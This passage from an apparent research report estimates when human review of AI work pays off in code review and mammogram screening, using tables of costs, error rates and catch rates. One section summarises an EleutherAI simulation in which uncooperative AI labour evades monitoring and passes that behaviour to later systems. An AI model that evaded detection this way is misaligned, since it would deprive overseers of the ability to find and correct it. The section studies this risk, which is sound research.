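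To estimate the effect of competition, researchers could compare similar firms before and after a rival without human review enters some local markets but not others. They could combine this comparison with the survey of managers suggested earlier.

None of these comparisons would show whether the firms were right to check less. To find out, the firms would have to keep checking a random sample of the work they no longer review, and compare the cost of errors in that work with the cost of reviewing all of it.

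## Which quantities change the result when the estimates are combined

Code review and mammogram reading have better data than most tasks in which people check AI, but neither has a measured value for every quantity in the net oversight penalty (k). The tables for both tasks mark each entry as measured on the task itself (m), borrowed from related data (b) or assumed (a). The last column gives the value of each quantity at which k changes sign if the others keep their central values.

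### Code review

The unit here is one code change written by an AI system.

| Quantity | Low | Central | High | k = 0 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review cost (h) | $25 (a) | $75 (b) | $150 (a) | $54, inside the range |
| Delay cost (vd) | $0 (a) | $20 (a) | $200 (a) | None: at $0, k is still $1.40 |
| AI error rate (e) | 5% (a) | 20% (b) | 40% (b) | 25%, inside |
| Catch rate (q) | 15% (b) | 50% (m) | 65% (a) | 63%, just inside |
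| False override rate (r) | 0% (a) | 1% (a) | 5% (a) | None: at 0%, k is still $15 |
| Borne loss (L) | $100 (a) | $800 (a) | $10,000 (a) | $1,033, inside |

At the central values, k is $21.40, so review is a handicap. But four of the six quantities could reverse that result without leaving their plausible ranges.

The review cost estimate combines data from two companies. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers wrote about 44 changes a month. If developers review as many changes as they write, eight hours a week comes to roughly 45 minutes per change, or $75 at an assumed $100 an hour.

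The error rate is estimated from bug fixes, which made up about 14% of changes at He and colleagues' company in early 2025. If each fix repaired one earlier change and review had already caught half of the faulty ones, about 28% of changes were faulty before review. Some of those faults presumably cost the firm nothing, so the central value is 20%. Fixes have since risen to about 20% of changes by the researchers' estimates, and the same reasoning then gives 40% faulty before review. The researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes repair new AI-written code or older defects.

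Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, provide the central catch rate. They collected bugs that reviewers caught before a change was merged and bugs that people found and fixed afterwards. The two groups were almost equal in size, which implies a catch rate of about 50%. The true rate is probably lower, because the data omit bugs that nobody found. A Mozilla study cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly found that in 54% of reviews, reviewers missed bugs in the changes they approved.

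Careless review could make the catch rate, q, much lower. At He and colleagues' company, about 31% of the changes that people reviewed in April 2026 received a written comment. Earlier studies cited in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) similarly found that 64.7% of changes received no comments. If reviewers catch half the bugs in changes they comment on and none in changes they approve without comment, q is about 15%.

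The three values for the borne loss represent an hour of repair work, a day of repair work and an outage that affects customers, and none of them is based on data. The next table shows how large the loss must be for review to break even at different error and catch rates, with the other quantities at their central values.

| AI error rate | q = 15% | q = 50% | q = 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never breaks even | $6,100 | $4,100 |
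| 20% | $4,300 | $1,030 | $780 |
| 40% | $1,800 | $490 | $370 |

If a bug costs the firm $100, review loses money in all nine cases. At $800 it saves money in three, and at $10,000 in eight. So even with better data on error and catch rates, many firms could not determine the sign of k without knowing what a bug costs them.

These figures leave out what reviewers learn from one another's code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a Microsoft study that found review is valuable mainly for sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain, not for catching deep logical errors. The learning benefit may be shrinking, since half of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said review had become less useful for learning new approaches, while 28% disagreed.

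### Reading mammograms

For mammograms, k compares AI plus one radiologist with AI alone. The MASAI trial didn't test AI alone, so these numbers are more speculative than the trial's quality might suggest.

| Quantity | Low | Central | High | k = 0 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review cost (h) | $2 (a) | $5 (a) | $15 (a) | $10, inside the range |
| Delay cost (vd) | $0 (a) | $0 (a) | $2 (a) | $5, outside |
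| AI error rate (e) | 0.1% (a) | 0.2% (b) | 0.4% (a) | 0.12%, inside |
| Catch rate (q) | 20% (m) | 30% (a) | 45% (m) | 17%, outside |
| False override rate (r) | 0% (a) | 0.01% (a) | 0.05% (a) | 0.035%, inside |
| Borne loss (L) | $1,000 (a) | $20,000 (a) | $200,000 (a) | $10,000, inside |

Here k is −$5, so the radiologist saves the provider money. The review cost assumes two minutes of reading at $150 an hour.

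Only missed cancers count as AI errors in this table. Gommers and colleagues counted 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds. If the AI had missed all of these cancers and radiologists had caught 30% of its misses, AI alone would have missed about 2.2 per 1,000. Some of the cancers were probably not yet visible at screening, so the central value is 2 per 1,000. The low and high catch rates come from the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

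The identity for k assumes that a false override does as much harm as an AI error. That assumption fails here because wrongly recalling a healthy woman causes worry and another appointment, which is far less harmful than leaving a cancer untreated. The table therefore counts each false recall as a hundredth of a missed cancer, so if radiologists wrongly recall 1% of healthy women, r is 0.01%. Without this adjustment, k would be about $193 and the radiologist would appear to do great harm. When errors are rare and severe, how harmful a false alarm is relative to an error can affect the result more than anything else in the formula.

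### Direction and pace

The six quantities in k determine whether oversight is a handicap. Selection strength (σ) and market contestability can't turn a saving into a handicap. If k is negative, a higher σ helps the firms that review.

By the share equation, oversight falls from 90% of a market to 10% in 4.39 ÷ (σκ) years, where κ is k as a share of revenue. The table assumes revenue of $500 per code change and $100 per mammogram. It uses the lowest estimate of σ from the factory data, a middle value, and the highest value after allowing for permanent cost advantages. The last column adds copying at the average rate in Mansfield's study, about 38% a year.

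| Case | κ | σ = 0.08 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1.7 | σ = 0.3, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review, central values | 4.3% | 1,280 years | 340 years | 60 years | 11 years |
| Code review, L = $100 | 17.2% | 320 years | 85 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| Mammograms, central values | −5% | No decline | No decline | No decline | Not applicable |
| Mammograms, L = $1,000 | 4.5% | 1,220 years | 325 years | 57 years | 11 years |

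Where k is positive, the decline takes from 15 years to more than 1,000 if it happens only through the growth and closure of firms. If managers also copy rivals at Mansfield's rate, it takes about a decade in each case. The pace therefore depends more on whether managers copy rivals than on where σ lies within its range. Many breast-screening programmes are public and don't compete for patients on price, so the last row applies only to private providers, if at all.

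Customers who can't change supplier could stop the decline well before 10%, unless managers dropped review themselves.

### When the quantities move together

The switching values above change one quantity at a time, but AI progress changes several at once. Yang and colleagues' benchmark can be used to estimate one of the links between them. They gave AI reviewers 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each with a known bug, and counted how often one of the reviewer's five most important comments identified the bug. The best system, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs at $2.97 per change. The best result five months earlier was 47.7%.

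If the firm runs this AI reviewer first and fixes everything it finds, the error rate that people face drops from 20% to 5.6%. But the remaining bugs are harder for people to catch too. The AI missed 28.1% of the bugs. People and AI together found 82.1%, so people caught 10.2 of those 28.1 percentage points, a catch rate of 36%, down from 50%.

Faster AI also lengthens the queue. If reviewers are busy 80% of the time, as in the earlier queueing example, one-eighth more output doubles the delay. The bonus needed to keep a reviewer careful also rises, from 10 to 49 times the reviewer's cost of attention. If the firm doesn't pay it, the catch rate might fall further, to an assumed 20%.

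The table adds these changes one after another. Review cost stays at $75 throughout.

| Change | e | q | vd | k | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20% | 50% | $20 | $21 | $1,030 |
| An AI reviewer checks first | 5.6% | 50% | $20 | $80 | $5,100 |
| People catch fewer of the remaining bugs | 5.6% | 36% | $20 | $86 | $8,700 |
| Output rises by one-eighth | 5.6% | 36% | $40 | $106 | $10,500 |
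| Reviewers become less attentive | 5.6% | 20% | $40 | $114 | $64,000 |

If only the error rate changes, review still pays when a bug costs more than $5,100, which is within the plausible range. With all the changes together, a bug would have to cost more than $64,000, far above that range. If inattention lowers r in proportion to q, this threshold falls to about $19,000, still above the range.

Several details could alter this result:

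- Yang and colleagues' AI reviewers did worse on company code, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. The bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project. A firm's error rate would then fall less, and human review would be worth more.
- AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs than minor ones. The bugs they leave may therefore cost less on average, which would make human review worth less.
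- The 36% assumes that people review as they would without the AI's comments. In a controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, AI-written reviews redirected developers' attention and led them to more minor problems, but not to more severe ones.
- Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change. The benchmark doesn't count how many were wrong, so the $2.97 leaves out the cost of dealing with false alarms.

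Larger changes may also lower the catch rate. The median change at He and colleagues' company grew from 35 to 61 lines, and reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change, according to research cited in *Does Order Matter?* (2026).

AI may also reduce the effort that human review takes, but the survey evidence doesn't show this yet. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said their review had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design, which suggests that AI deals with some of the simpler problems. But 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. Developers who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

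Choosing which changes to review makes a bigger difference. The AI reviewers missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. Suppose the tenth of changes that have these features contains half of the bugs the AI missed. The error rate in that tenth is 28%. If people review only those changes, with a catch rate of 36%, the queue almost disappears and k is about $4, with a break-even loss of about $840. A firm might then keep human review for that tenth of its changes and drop it for the rest.

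### Sampling many parameters at once

A 2026 simulation by EleutherAI, an AI research group, offers a precedent for varying many uncertain quantities together. It models AI development, not markets, so its results can't replace any estimate above. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one. Uncooperative labour makes future systems harder to oversee and tends to pass on that behaviour. The model has four main processes:

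1. Each pool reproduces itself in the next generation of systems.
2. Cooperative labour accidentally produces some uncooperative labour, which EleutherAI calls leakage.
3. People and cooperative AI find misbehaviour and fix it.
4. Uncooperative AI develops ways to avoid detection, while growing automation makes all systems harder to monitor.

With EleutherAI's central values, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls that line somewhat arbitrary. Any one of these changes would bring the share below 10%:

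- leakage at about half the central estimate of 6.2%
- uncooperative labour reproducing less than 70% as effectively as cooperative labour
- about three times as much monitoring, or an equivalent natural advantage for monitoring over evasion
- a rate of fixing known problems about six times as high

Changing only the initial uncooperative share or the leakage from human developers makes no difference in the long run.

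EleutherAI then drew values for seven parameters independently at random. It discarded draws in which monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour would currently be changing by more than 10 percentage points a year. In 35% of the remaining draws, the uncooperative share ended below 10%.

The 35% depends heavily on the sampled ranges. Reproduction at 70% lies outside its range, which starts at 85%, and the required advantage for monitoring lies just outside its range too. Leakage is the only one of the three that can make the central case safe by itself within the sampled values. The central case becomes safe when leakage falls below roughly 3%, which happens in about 37% of draws before any are discarded. If the lower end of the main leakage range were 1.5% instead of 0.6%, that share would be only about 21%. The 35% is therefore partly a result of how wide a range EleutherAI chose for leakage,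 which is poorly known, and it isn't a forecast.

EleutherAI acknowledges that several important parameters are based on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments. Its model also treats all observed misbehaviour as if it could reproduce itself, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. The model also assumes that corrections never fall on cooperative labour by mistake, which amounts to a false override rate of zero.

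A simulation of k could improve on drawing each quantity independently by including the links between quantities and discarding combinations that contradict a firm's records. For example, the central values for code review imply that reviewers correct or spoil 10.8% of changes. A firm whose reviewers alter 25% could rule out that combination of values, even without knowing e, q or r separately.

### The missing estimates, ranked

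The estimates ranked first below are those that could reverse the sign of k in both tasks, or shorten a decline from centuries to about a decade. The two middle columns show how k changes as each quantity moves from its low value to its high value.

| Rank | Missing estimate | k, code review | k, mammograms | Why it has this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Borne loss | $86 to −$825 | $4.50 to −$95 | Reverses the sign in both, with the widest effect |
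| 2 | Rate at which firms copy rivals that drop review | No effect | No effect | Shortens the central code case from 340 years to 11 |
| 3 | AI error rate | $83 to −$60 | $1 to −$17 | Reverses the sign in both |
| 4 | Review cost | −$29 to $96 | −$8 to $5 | Reverses the sign in both, but is easy to record |
| 5 | Catch rate | $77 to −$3 | −$1 to −$11 | Reverses the sign in code review |
| 6 | False override rate | $15 to $47 | −$7 to $3 | Reverses the sign for mammograms |
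| 7 | Selection strength and contestability | No effect | No effect | Change the pace, mostly over many decades |
| 8 | Delay cost | $1 to $201 | −$5 to −$3 | Reverses neither |

Assuming a wider range for a quantity increases its effect on the result, and the borne loss has the widest range. But it would still reverse the sign of the result in code review if its range were only $400 to $2,000. Delay cost would rank much higher in live customer service or trading.

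**Borne loss.** Software firms could adapt the method Yang and colleagues used to find bugs, which traces the lines altered in a repair back to the change that introduced the fault. In a manual check of 40 bugs from the full collection process, 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected. A firm would add up the repair hours, refunds and profit lost from departing customers for a random sample of such bugs. A few hundred bugs might give a usable estimate of ordinary losses, but rare outages would need separate data pooled across many firms. Private screening providers could similarly link missed cancers to what they paid in compensation and legal costs.

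To measure copying among firms, researchers could recruit managers whose firms review AI output and tell a random half how many comparable firms have reduced review. Six months later, they would check each firm's actual practice. If 10% of the uninformed managers and 15% of the informed ones had cut review, about 680 managers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would measure how managers respond to the information, but a separate survey would have to establish how often they get such information about competitors.

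**AI error rate.** A firm could estimate this rate by applying the earlier method of two independent checkers to a random sample of AI-written changes that have passed all automated checks. In the same study, it could measure reviewers' catch rate by planting bugs in the ordinary review queue, with a safeguard to stop anyone from merging them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted bugs, and they found between 0% and 100% of them depending on how much specialist knowledge a bug required. A study of people would therefore need a realistic mix of bugs. If half of the reviewers saw an AI reviewer's comments first, about 190 planted bugs in each group would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 36%. The study would need more bugs if the same few people reviewed many of them.
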